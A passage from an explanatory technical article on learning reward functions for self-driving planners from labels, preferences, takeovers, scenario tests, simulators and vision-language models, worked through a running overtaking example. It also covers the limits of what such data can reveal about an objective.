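4. What remains is P(τ₁ beats τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log(π(τ₁)/π₀(τ₁)) − log(π(τ₂)/π₀(τ₂))))). Training adjusts the policy itself to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose the reference policy chooses each of the four drives behind the lorry 25% of the time, and β is 1. With the judge's weights, the best policy then chooses A 60% of the time, B 36%, and C and D 2% each. The maximum entropy model gives the same probabilities, so with a uniform reference, DPO and maximum entropy IRL describe the same policy but learn it from different evidence. The logarithm of each probability divided by 25% gives implicit rewards of 0.875 for A, 0.375 for B and −2.625 for C and D. These are 2.625 below the judge's rewards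 of 3.5, 3, 0 and 0. The difference is log Z, which varies between scenes, so an engineer can't compare implicit rewards across scenes. DPO also gives the engineer no weights to inspect.

Since only the difference counts, DPO can also lower the probability of the preferred drive. If A over C is the only comparison, a policy that goes from 25% on each to 20% on A and 1% on C fits that comparison much better. The freed probability can go to B or D. If D, which uses the shoulder, never appeared in a comparison, nothing in the data keeps its probability from rising.

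Much therefore depends on which pairs the planner trains on. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), driving versions of DPO differ mainly in how they build their pairs. DriveDPO combines similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores, so the planner learns to reject trajectories that look human but are unsafe. CSN uses rankings of several trajectories instead of single pairs. Other methods take their pairs from takeovers or from another model's judgements. Yang and colleagues warn that the gain may be small if the paired trajectories don't expose a real trade-off, for instance between comfort and safety.

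### Good and bad drives without pairs

DPO still can't learn from a label on a single drive, but *Kahneman–Tversky optimization* (KTO) can. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues published KTO in 2024, also for language models. They named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

KTO takes the implicit reward from DPO without the unknown constant, *r*(τ) = log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)), and compares it with a reference point *z*. The value of a labelled drive is

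- 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*r* − *z*))) if the label is good;
- 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*z* − *r*))) if the label is bad.

Training minimises the average of 1 minus this value, with separate multipliers for good and bad drives in case one kind is rarer or matters more. The first formula gives the likelihood of a good label from the four kinds of evidence, with *z* as the cut-off, and the second gives the likelihood of a bad label.

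KTO differs from an ordinary fit to labels in two ways. The first is how it treats labels that the policy strongly contradicts. A maximum likelihood fit minimises the negative logarithm of the value, so these labels influence the policy most, whereas in KTO they have little influence. For example, if β is 1, a good drive with an implicit reward 4 below the reference point has only about a fourteenth of the influence of a drive exactly at the reference point. This protects the policy from wrong labels, but it also reduces the influence of correct labels for the drives the policy gets most wrong.

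The second difference is that *z* is an average of implicit rewards, not the judge's own standard. It measures how much more or less likely the new policy makes typical drives than the reference policy does. KTO can therefore use a scene in which every drive is bad, which DPO can't, but it doesn't learn what level of driving the judge would accept.

*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) presents EMPlan, a driving planner that uses KTO. EMPlan starts with a list of 256 typical trajectories, adjusts each to fit the scene, predicts their scores and drives the best one. Because the list is finite, the planner can turn its scores into a probability for every trajectory, which both DPO and KTO require.

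The trajectory labels come from rule-based scores rather than human annotators. A simulator scores each trajectory on collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress, with a small term for similarity to the recorded human drive. The formula adds the logarithms of the main scores, so a collision score near zero acts much like a prohibition, making the total very low regardless of progress. Chen and colleagues keep the quarter of the candidates closest to the human drive. Of these, candidates with a total above −0.6 count as good and those below −1.0 as bad. The ones in between, which are safe but not especially good, supply the reference point, because the researchers were concerned that an average over all candidates would mostly reflect the many unsafe ones.

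On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving in which other road users don't react to the car, this stage of training raised the planner's score from 88.3 to 89.6 out of 100. That was the highest score among the learned planners Chen and colleagues compared, though the human drives scored 94.8. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from KTO, because the same stage also trained the planner directly on the rule-based totals, and they did not test that training without KTO. When they kept KTO but replaced the totals with the separate scores from the first stage of training, the planner reached 89.0.

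The benchmark's score combines the same five measures that produced the labels, so the test shows that the planner learned to satisfy those measures. It does not show whether a passenger would agree with the labels. KTO is also less useful when a simulator already scores every trajectory than when a person can only mark drives as good or bad.

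## Labels from takeovers, tests, simulators and other models

Serious faults are rare in recorded traffic and dangerous to stage on a real road, and people need time to watch and judge every drive. Even Waymo's raters scored only three candidates per scene. Developers therefore look for labels that other work already produces, such as when a driver grabs the wheel or a planner fails a test, or that a program can generate by the million. These labels still reflect the standard of some person, who may be a nervous driver, an engineer who picked a threshold or the designer of a scoring formula, and a model trained on them will learn that standard.

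### How much danger a takeover shows

When a human driver takes control from the automated system, the car can save the recording at no extra cost. Few of these takeovers are narrow escapes. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) screened 5,781 takeovers at speeds above 3 metres per second. Time to collision, the time left before an impact if nobody changes course or speed, was measurable in 3,662 of them and fell below two seconds in 142, or 4% of those. The car braked harder than 5 metres per second squared in 85 of the 5,781.

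These figures don't show that the other takeovers were unnecessary. A driver who takes over early enough prevents the measurements that would have justified the takeover. A driver may also take over because the car is about to miss an exit, which is a fault even though it endangers nobody. The vehicle's motion alone therefore often can't show whether the label "bad" is right.

### Learning from 11,162 takeovers

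*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The drivers and safety testers supervising the cars labelled driving as bad by intervening. The car saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after each takeover. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the raw logs, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacles for 22.3%. Removing faulty recordings left 11,162 segments with about four million frames.

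The cars' planner proposes 32 six-second trajectories and follows the one it ranks highest until it replans a tenth of a second later. Direct imitation would train it to reproduce the trajectory the car drove in the six seconds after each moment. Suppose the car approaches a slow lorry without reacting, and the driver takes over at the last moment and swerves into the overtaking lane. The recorded trajectory that starts three seconds before the takeover consists of three seconds of driving towards the lorry and three seconds of swerving, so a planner that imitates it learns to swerve late.

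Ren and colleagues avoid this in four steps:

1. Build a set of alternatives for each moment. Five of them are the driver's correction, moved earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The rest are the planner's own 32 trajectories and three randomly stretched copies of each.
2. Train a network, the scorer, to rate trajectories in a given scene.
3. In the six seconds before each takeover, replace the recorded trajectory as the training target if the best alternative outscores it by more than 0.1. Keep the recorded trajectory everywhere else.
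4. Retrain the parts of the planner that propose and select trajectories to match these targets.

Moving a correction earlier means copying the shape of a later stretch of path to the car's present position. This works on a straight road, but on a sharply curved ramp some copies ran outside the drivable area. The researchers discard a copy if its initial speed or heading is too far from the car's own, and rely on the scorer to reject other unsuitable copies.

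The scorer learns from ordinary driving and from takeovers together. Let *s*(τ) be its score for a trajectory, τ\* the recorded trajectory, and τ′ the alternative closest to it. For a moment in the six seconds before a takeover, the loss is

−*q* log(exp(*s*(τ′)) / Σ exp(*s*(τ))) + log(1 + exp(*s*(τ\*) − *m*)).

The sum runs over all the alternatives, and *m* is the logarithm of the average of exp(*s*(τ)) over them. The first term has the form of the maximum entropy model and trains the scorer to favour whatever resembles the recording. Its weight *q* is 0.1 before a takeover. At all other times *q* is 1 and the second term drops out, so human driving after a takeover and uninterrupted automated driving serve as good examples.

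The second term, which carries the negative label, is the negative logarithm of the probability of a "bad" label in the cut-off model, with *m* as the cut-off. Suppose drive C is the recording, and the scorer gives A 3.5, B 3 and D 0, which puts the cut-off at 2.9. The term is 0.75 if C scores 3 and 0.05 if C scores 0. The label is *unpaired* because it doesn't specify which alternative would have been better. Raising the score of D, the pass on the shoulder, would also reduce the term, so the scorer has to learn from the good examples that D is no improvement.

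For the test, the researchers rebuilt 596 scenes from held-out takeovers so that a simulator could render what the cameras would see wherever the planner drove the car. A run succeeded if it passed automatic checks, including checks for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs. The table gives success rates over the 587 scenes with valid runs.

| Situation | Original planner | Direct imitation | Ren and colleagues' method |
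|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All scenes | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

### Late and unnecessary takeovers

Late and unnecessary takeovers cause different kinds of label error. After a late takeover, the recording contains a fault, but the correction is a poor example to copy. An unnecessary takeover labels driving as bad when nothing was wrong with it.

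The method uses time shifts to account for drivers reacting late. With only the half-second shift, 75.25% of runs succeeded. Shifts of up to 1.5 seconds gave 75.93%, and shifts of up to 2.5 seconds gave 81.48%. The larger shifts seem to matter most, which would make sense if drivers often reacted a couple of seconds late. But raising the number of stretched copies from three to five lowered success to 78.62%. Ren and colleagues give only one figure for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

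Unnecessary takeovers are harder to handle, because the loss treats the six seconds before every takeover as negative, whatever the driver's reason. The harm is limited because the planner's original trajectory is among the alternatives and can become the target, and because similar driving that nobody interrupted counts as good elsewhere in the data. Occasional unnecessary takeovers should therefore average out, but systematic ones will not. If drivers habitually take over beside lorries, for example, the scorer will learn to avoid driving beside lorries.

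The six-second window also causes mislabeling. When an example starts just before a takeover, nearly all of its six recorded seconds are human driving, so the loss marks the driver's correction as bad even if it was prompt. Bad driving can also be labeled good, for example when the car tailgates and the driver tolerates it instead of taking over.

Comparisons between versions of the method support using negative labels and replacing targets selectively. The full method reached 81.39% success, compared with 77.16% on the same scenes when the scorer was trained without negative labels. The full method replaced 34% of the targets before takeovers. Removing the six-second limit and the 0.1 margin raised that share to 78% and lowered success to 79.36%.

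Nobody counted the unnecessary takeovers, however, or checked how the scorer handled them. The test scenes also came from takeovers, so they don't show whether the new planner drives worse where the old one had no trouble. Drivers intervened most often because of navigation, but a collision check can't detect a missed exit.

*DRARL* (2025) filters out false alarms before training. It searches each recording for road users whose behaviour could explain the takeover. If it finds none, it classes the takeover as casual and discards it. Otherwise it builds a simulated environment around the cause for training the planner. This should remove many takeovers made out of nervousness, but it would probably also discard a takeover for a missed exit, since no other road user caused it.

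### Takeovers by a program

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had no public takeover recordings, so in *TakeAD* they simulated the driver as well. A rule-based program with perfect information about the road and traffic ran alongside the planner in the CARLA simulator. It took control for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the planner's by more than 0.2 on the simulator's scale. The people who wrote the program and chose that threshold therefore decided what counted as bad. Some of the actions counted as bad may only have differed from the program's choice. For example, if the planner stays behind a lorry and the program would have pulled out, the steering gap alone can trigger a takeover.

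Each takeover supplies pairs in which the program's action is preferred to the planner's most probable one. The planner first trains by imitating the program's corrections, then trains on the pairs with a variant of direct preference optimization that needs no reference policy. The researchers then let the new planner drive, collect fresh takeovers and repeat. On 220 test routes, four rounds raised the success rate from 25.35% to 40.83%, and the driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for violations, from 61.82 to 71.39. In a one-round comparison, imitation alone reached a success rate of 29.82%, the pairs alone 33.18% and the combination 34.88%. The program itself completes 83.49% of the routes.

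Pairs suit this setting because the program and the planner choose an action at the same instant, and the program is not slow to react. Ren and colleagues preferred unpaired labels for road recordings because nobody can see how the planner's six-second plan would have turned out after a takeover. When they tried pairs modelled on this approach, success was 76.31%, five points below their own method. But they used the recorded takeover trajectories, including the late corrections, as the preferred side of each pair, so the result is better evidence against pairing late corrections than against pairs in general.

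### Passing and failing scenario tests

Manufacturers already check planners against *scenario tests*. A test puts the planner in a fixed situation, such as following a braking car, and measures whether some feature of the resulting drive stays within a threshold. When a test fails, an engineer usually adjusts the planner's weights by hand and reruns the test. Fischer, Werling and colleagues automate this adjustment in *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing*.

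They write each test as a number *f* that is zero or more when the planner passes. For a limit on acceleration, *f* is the limit minus the highest acceleration in the drive. For trial weights *w*, the planner drives every scenario, and the likelihood of passing test *i* is

P(pass *i* | *w*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*f*ᵢ)).

Multiplying these over all the tests gives the likelihood of the weights. A bad failure lowers the likelihood much more than a near miss, while exceeding a threshold by a wide margin raises it almost no further. Doing extremely well on one test therefore can't make up for failing another, at least when the tests use comparable units. The algorithm also increases the importance of tests that are currently failing.

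Suppose an engineer writes two tests for the car behind the lorry. The car must spend no more than 1.5 seconds too close to the lorry, and it must cover at least 400 metres. With the progress weight at 1 and the lane weight at −2, three trial values for the closeness weight give the following results.

| Closeness weight | Drive the planner chooses | Closeness test | Progress test | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
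| −0.2 | C (cuts in) | fails by 2.5 | passes by 2 | 0.07 |
| −1.5 | A (overtakes cleanly) | passes by 0.5 | passes by 1 | 0.46 |
| −3 | B (waits) | passes by 1.5 | fails by 1 | 0.22 |

The two tests favor opposite behaviors, and only A satisfies both. But every set of weights that leads the planner to choose A has the same likelihood, so the closeness weight can be anywhere between −2 and −1/3, the same range that a demonstration of A allowed.

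No formula gives the best weights, because a small change in them can switch the planner to another drive, so the algorithm searches at random. It proposes new weights near the current ones, runs the planner on all the scenarios again, and usually keeps the proposal if the likelihood rises. As the search goes on, it accepts fewer and fewer proposals that lower the likelihood.

In simulated car-following, the search raised the planner's pass rate from 47.5% to 100% on the training tests and from 55% to 100% on tests it had not trained on. Fischer and colleagues also used drone recordings of real traffic at a merging site. After learning from six tests in three situations, the planner passed 24 of 30 tests in 15 new situations. The researchers doubt that any weights could pass all 30, because the tests came from drivers with different styles.

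In principle, the people who design the tests decide what is bad, and no one needs to demonstrate good driving. In these experiments, though, a program set the thresholds from example drives, requiring the planner to end at about the same speed and distance from the car ahead as in the example. The simulated examples came from a planner with known weights. Relative to the weight on speed, the learned weight on jerk is about 40 times that planner's. The planner with the learned weights still passed every test because none measured jerk.

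### Made-up failures

A learner can also get bad examples from good driving that has been distorted on a computer. An early and influential case is Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), which used about 60 days of expert driving. The recordings contained no collisions, and a network that only imitated them got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

The researchers took recorded drives, moved the car by up to half a metre at the midpoint and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path through the new point. Some of these paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and the researchers kept them on purpose. They also added penalties to the training loss. The collision penalty is the average, over every pixel of a map seen from above, of

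P(the car covers the pixel) × (1 if another road user covers it, otherwise 0).

A similar penalty applied to pixels off the road. The distorted drives had a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the network would not learn to drive erratically. In the final version, the researchers also switched off imitation for a random half of the training examples, so the network learned from those only through penalties like these.

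Each version was tested in 20 variations of each situation. The versions that always imitated hit a parked car about half the time, compared with 10% for the final version. When the car started out of position on a bend, pure imitation never recovered, while the final version always did. However, the final version was too aggressive behind a slow car and twice clipped the edge of the road while trying to pass.

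Bansal and colleagues defined bad driving by choosing which behaviors to penalize. Their collision penalty applies when the car overlaps another vehicle but not when it passes very close to one, so it would be zero for drive C, which cuts in without touching anyone.

### Millions of drives scored by one formula

Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, generate failures on a much larger scale and give each one a score. Their method, DriveSTA, bends and stretches the recorded drive in each scene. An offset of ten metres forwards at the end makes a faster drive, and a sideways offset makes a different path. A simulator follows each candidate while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score comes from the fixed formula of the NAVSIM benchmark,

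score = 100 × no collision × on drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12,

with each part between 0 and 1. No person judges any of the drives. The benchmark's designers made the judgement once, when they chose the parts and their weights.

The formula combines prohibitions with trade-offs. Suppose the shoulder is not part of the drivable area, progress counts as a share of 600 metres, and only C fails the time-to-collision check. Then A scores 93, B 79, C 58 and D 0. C loses the same 42 points whether it spends one second or four at a dangerous distance.

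Of the candidates from real scenes, 49% scored 100 and 34% scored zero, which shows how easily a small change can ruin a good drive. The planner learns to imitate varied candidates that score at least 95 and pass further checks, about 27 per scene. A scorer trains on up to 3,072 candidates per scene from across the whole score range, including failures, to predict the formula's result. On the road, the planner proposes 64 trajectories and follows the one with the highest predicted score.

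The full system scored 95.1 on NAVSIM, and 95.6 with additional synthetic scenes, slightly above the 94.8 of the recorded human drives. The successes seem to have contributed more than the failures. At an earlier stage of the system, adding the high-scoring targets raised the result by 0.64 points, while training on the stored drives from across the score range lowered it by 0.11. The scorer was already receiving fresh labels for the planner's own 64 proposals, and these may have included enough failures without the stored ones.

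Outscoring the human drives on this measure doesn't necessarily mean driving better than people. In 55% of the scenes with targets, at least one alternative outscored the human, and almost all the human drives that scored below 95 had lost points for slow progress alone. Some of those drivers were probably too hesitant. Others may have had a reason that the formula omits, such as staying behind a lorry because their exit was 500 metres away. Yang and colleagues argue that fixed rules in general often miss whether a lane change looks natural or whether a car gives way at the right moment. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are only as valid as the formula and that recorded traffic can't respond to a different manoeuvre.

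### Labels from vision-language models

Developers hope that a vision-language model can recognise things that formulas omit. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose one of twelve trajectories from an existing planner for each scene. They gave it camera images from the past four seconds, the car's speed and route, and each trajectory drawn on a map, and prompted it to consider the important objects and risks before choosing. They then paired its choice with each of the other eleven trajectories and trained the planner on the pairs by direct preference optimization.

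They used Waymo's rated scenes, so they could measure the result with the Rater Feedback Score, which rewards staying close to trajectories that human raters scored highly. The last column shows the average distance from the trajectory the raters liked best.

| Training | Rater Feedback Score | Distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original planner | 7.29 | 3.20 |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
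| Imitating the raters' favourite | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation, then pairs from the raters | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation, then Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 |

The best version scored 11.94% above the original planner and 4.07% above imitation. Most of the gain over the original planner therefore came from imitating trajectories that people had chosen. Gemini's pairs added 0.32 points when used after imitation, but only 0.15 on their own.

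The direct evidence that its choices match human judgement is weaker. The trajectories it picked scored 7.30 on average, compared with 7.23 for the planner's own first choices and about 7.08 that would be expected from picking one of the twelve at random. Xu and colleagues attribute the small difference to the scoring method, in which moving closer to a rated trajectory often earns no extra points. If they are right, this comparison can't show close agreement with the raters.

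The last row of the table also does not show that Gemini judges better than people, because Gemini supplied eleven pairs per scene and the raters' scores supplied three. Gemini's pairs also consisted of the planner's own proposals, and correcting errors the planner actually makes may help more than comparing trajectories it would never generate. The raters' pairs brought the planner closer to the trajectory that people liked best. A fairer test would have people and Gemini choose among the same twelve trajectories.

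Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, trained a model to replace the scoring formula where a simulator lacks the detailed maps and object positions that the formula needs. They collected recorded drives, similar manoeuvres from other scenes and planners' proposals, many of them faulty, and labelled each on seven measures. Five come from the NAVSIM formula. The sixth, whether the car followed its route, comes from a simple rule that checks whether the car ends up close enough sideways to where the recorded car went. Qwen3.5, a larger vision-language model, scores the seventh, legality, giving 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. It also writes explanations for the scores, which the smaller model learns to produce too.

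The trained model matched the legality labels on 97.6% of 5,000 test samples. Those labels come from the same process as the training data, so the figure measures agreement with Qwen3.5 rather than with traffic law. Violations were also rare, so a model that called every drive legal would score well. The trained model was right about collisions, which a simulator can check, only 80.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with human raters.

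They also used the model's scores as a reward for reinforcement learning. The planner's driving score in CARLA rose from 40.2 to 51.4, compared with 55.0 when the reward came from the formula. Adding the model's scores for legality and route-following to the formula gave 57.1. The learned reward is therefore a usable substitute when the formula can't be computed, and combining the two gives a modest improvement. Comfort fell sharply in all three cases, from 42.9 to between 11.4 and 19.2.

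Better evidence would come from pairs of drives that people have judged. *DriveCritic* (2025) provides preferences between a human trajectory and an alternative in difficult scenes. People preferred the human trajectory in 608 of 663 test pairs where lane-keeping conflicted with progress, and in 304 of 503 where only progress differed. Progress alone often didn't determine which trajectory they preferred, which is a reason for caution about the alternatives in DriveSTA that beat human drives on progress.

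Even these preferences may not be purely human. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests scoring methods on validation pairs from the same collection, and says that GPT-4 annotated the labels and people verified them. Someone checking a proposed answer may accept it even if they would have chosen differently on their own. The researchers also removed pairs without a clear preference, which left 862. This makes high agreement easier to reach, because people would probably have disagreed with each other about the removed pairs.

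## What labelled drives can and cannot establish about an objective

An engineer who fits a reward to labelled drives usually wants more than a summary of the labels. The weights should express what people want from a car, so that a planner can use them on roads that nobody has labelled. That step relies on four premises:

1. The people's objective depends only on features that the learner measures.
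2. People label drives according to that objective.
3. The learner has the right model of how an objective produces labels.
4. The labelled drives cover the situations that the car will meet.

If all four conditions hold and there are enough labels, the fitted weights are the people's objective, or close enough to it for planning. But any of the four can fail while the weights still fit the labels very well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the weights match that objective.

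### When a feature is missing

Suppose the learner does not measure time outside the lane. Drive D, the pass on the hard shoulder, then looks ideal, with 600 metres of progress and no time too close to anyone. Fitting the judge's scores by least squares gives a weight of 0.36 on progress and −0.41 on closeness. Under these weights D scores 2.2 and A scores 1.4, so the car passes on the shoulder. Omitting the measurement also distorts the closeness penalty, which falls from 1.5 to 1.14 times the weight on progress.

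Good and bad labels fail in different ways. D is labelled bad and B is labelled good, and the only remaining difference between them is that D made more progress, so any weights that fit all four labels must penalise progress. For example, with weights of −1 on progress and −0.1 on closeness, and a cut-off of −5.5, the learner gets every label right but the car stays parked.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured the effect of a missing feature on a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. They wrote the true reward, used it to generate comparisons, fitted a neural network reward to those comparisons and trained a policy on the fitted reward. When the learner could observe the food, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. When the learner could not, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but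 spilled the food, and success fell to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time, so the failure came from the reward the learner inferred without observing the food, not from any difficulty in doing the task.

Measuring everything is risky, because irrelevant features may happen to correlate with good behaviour. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a simple example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and an agent can mistake running right for the goal. Tien and colleagues found the same kind of error in a robot arm trained to reach a target. High joint speeds were slightly more common in the good examples, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Its performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features left in. In another task, scratching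 an itch, the learner had all the necessary low-level measurements and still failed. Adding a feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place helped, while more data and a larger network did not.

The best defence is that engineers can often detect a missing feature. An engineer who sees a negative weight on progress knows that something is wrong. If the weight is forced to be positive, the label on D becomes impossible to fit, and the engineer can see why by watching D again. Two drives with identical features and opposite labels also suggest that a feature is missing. These checks suit a short list of features. A neural network with hundreds of inputs can usually fit the awkward label some other way, so the engineer gets no warning.

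### Whether labels express what people want

People often agree when they judge driving, but the median annotator in the study by Helou and colleagues differed from the pooled answer about one time in six. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also got people to apply a different standard by training them in it, so a label partly reflects the labelling guide.

Pooling the labels of people who disagree can produce an objective that none of them holds. Take the judge with a closeness weight of −1.5 and a lenient judge with −0.5, both with a cut-off of 2. Drive C scores 0 with the first judge's weight and 4 with the second's, so they call it good 12% and 88% of the time. Their pooled labels for C are half good and half bad, which puts its score at the cut-off and implies a closeness weight of −1. If overtaking means spending one and a half seconds too close, a car using the pooled weight overtakes,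 although the first judge would have waited. The labels don't establish whether this is a fair compromise, though an engineer may think it is.

When several people label the same drive, any disagreement between them is visible, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a problem that no amount of observation can reveal. They model a person as a reward and a decision procedure, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward can produce any behaviour under some decision procedure. A driver who cuts in ahead of the lorry may not mind being close to other cars, or may mind a great deal and misjudge the gap. Logically, the driver could even regard cutting in as the worst option and reliably choose the worst.

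Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this favours absurd answers here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. One of the shortest explanations is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do. Reversing both the reward and the decision procedure in any sensible explanation also gives another explanation of about the same length. An explanation that people would accept has to include many details about human error, so it is probably much longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without proving it.

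Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they err, which observation alone can't supply. One such assumption, built into the maximum entropy model, is that errors are random and better drives are more likely.

A "bad" label alone doesn't establish what the judge prefers, because labelling is also behaviour. Someone who marks drive C as bad may dislike cutting in, or may like it and press the wrong button every time. Interpreting "bad" as a reward below the judge's cut-off is a normative assumption. It is fairly safe, and it rules out the reversed explanation, in which the judge likes cutting in.

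It doesn't correct systematic errors, however. Suppose that judges watching on video notice only half of the time a car spends too close. They see C as too close for two seconds and rate it 3 instead of 0. The learner measures four seconds, so it infers a closeness weight of −0.75, half the true weight, and further labels from the same videos would support the same wrong weight.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes and often agree, so people must share some normative assumptions. An engineer can use this agreement by checking a learned reward on cases that nobody disputes.

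### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Even with a reliable judge and the right labelling formula, several rewards can predict exactly the same data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward would go unnoticed with unlimited data. Three of these changes matter most here:

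- *Scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- A *shift* adds the same amount to the reward of every drive.
- *Potential-based shaping* moves reward around within a drive. It gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step. Over a whole drive, everything cancels except Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

For example, let the potential be 2 in the overtaking lane and 0 everywhere else. Pulling out then adds 2 points and pulling back in subtracts 2, so the total is unchanged for any drive that begins and ends in the original lane.

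The table shows which changes each kind of evidence can reveal. It assumes that all the drives start in the same situation, the shaping leaves each drive's total unchanged, and the learner knows how consistent the person is. Skalse and colleagues analysed demonstrations, comparisons and exact scores, while the rows for labels follow from the cut-off formula.

| Evidence | Scaling | Shift | Shaping |
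|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect driver | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Demonstrations by a maximum entropy driver | visible | hidden | hidden |
| Comparisons by a perfectly consistent judge | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Comparisons by a Bradley–Terry judge | visible | hidden | hidden |
| Labels with an unknown cut-off | visible | hidden | hidden |
| Labels with a known cut-off | visible | visible | hidden |
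| Exact scores | visible | visible | hidden |

Demonstrations and comparisons can reveal the scale of the weights only if the learner knows how consistent the person is, because doubling every weight and halving the consistency leaves all the probabilities the same. Demonstrations from a perfect driver leave much more undetermined than these three changes, since any reward with the same best actions fits them equally well.

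Most of this ambiguity is harmless to a planner that compares whole drives, because none of the three changes alters which drive is best. A hidden shift matters only when the planner has to check whether the best drive is acceptable. Shaping matters if the planner plans only a few seconds ahead. In the example, it would count the 2 points gained by pulling out but not the 2 lost by pulling back in, so it would overtake too readily. Comparing clips would expose the shaping, because a clip that ends in the overtaking lane keeps the extra points. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of clips of every length rule out shaping.

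Chance adds an ambiguity that can be dangerous. Suppose a careful overtake is worth 3.5 points before any penalty, and waiting is worth 3. If one overtake in a thousand ends in a collision, and the penalty for a collision is 30 points, the average penalty is 0.03 per overtake. A reward that subtracted 0.03 for every overtake and nothing for collisions would lead to the same driving, so demonstrations can't separate the two. On an icy road, the chance of a collision might rise to one in ten. With the collision penalty, overtaking is then worth 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the car waits. With the fixed penalty, overtaking is still worth 3.47, so the car pulls out.

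Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward can depend on the outcome of an action, and outcomes change in enough situations, demonstrations place essentially no limit on the reward in the new conditions. No number of good demonstrations can separate the two rewards above, but marking a single drive that ended in a crash would, because they assign it values of −26.5 and 3.47.

### Learning without a perfect driver

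Researchers call all the rewards that fit the evidence the *feasible reward set*. Most work on it assumes that at least one demonstrator drives perfectly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace this with a declared limit on how bad each demonstrator is. A reward stays in the set if, for every demonstrator *k*,

best possible average reward − average reward of demonstrator *k* ≤ ε*ₖ*.

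Labelled drives can show that the best drive is one nobody demonstrated. In a version of the lorry example without the shoulder, one driver always waits, another always cuts in, and nobody demonstrates A, the clean overtake. We know that waiting is at most 1 point worse than the best option, so 5 + *c* ≤ 4 and the closeness weight *c* is at most −1. We also know that cutting in is at most 4 points worse than the best, so 5 + *c* − (6 + 4*c*) ≤ 4 and *c* is at least −5/3. A is the best drive for every *c* between these limits.

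A "bad" label on drive C gives a lower bound on the closeness penalty, and a declared limit on how bad C is gives an upper bound. A similar limit on drive D would give an upper bound on the lane penalty.

Kim and colleagues prove that the set can only shrink as demonstrators are added. They also show that it comes close to the set a perfect driver would have produced if some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal. More surprisingly, this can also happen without any good driver, if every seriously wrong reward makes some demonstrator look worse than the declared limit. That condition can be met when the demonstrators cover enough situations and their limits are tight.

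The idea was tested on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. The test measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the learned reward. This shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all 20. For a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method favours whatever demonstrators do often, and most of them did not use most shortcuts.

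The result depends on limits that someone has to declare. If we declared the driver who cuts in to be at most 3 points worse than the best, when the true figure is 3.5, *c* would have to be at least −4/3. That excludes the judge's actual weight of −1.5, and the data would not reveal the error. Limits that are too generous are safer but exclude fewer rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance, but they regard how to choose them in a principled way as an open problem. The remaining rewards can also include useless ones, such as one that values everything equally. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be poor, which in effect uses that policy as a negative demonstration.

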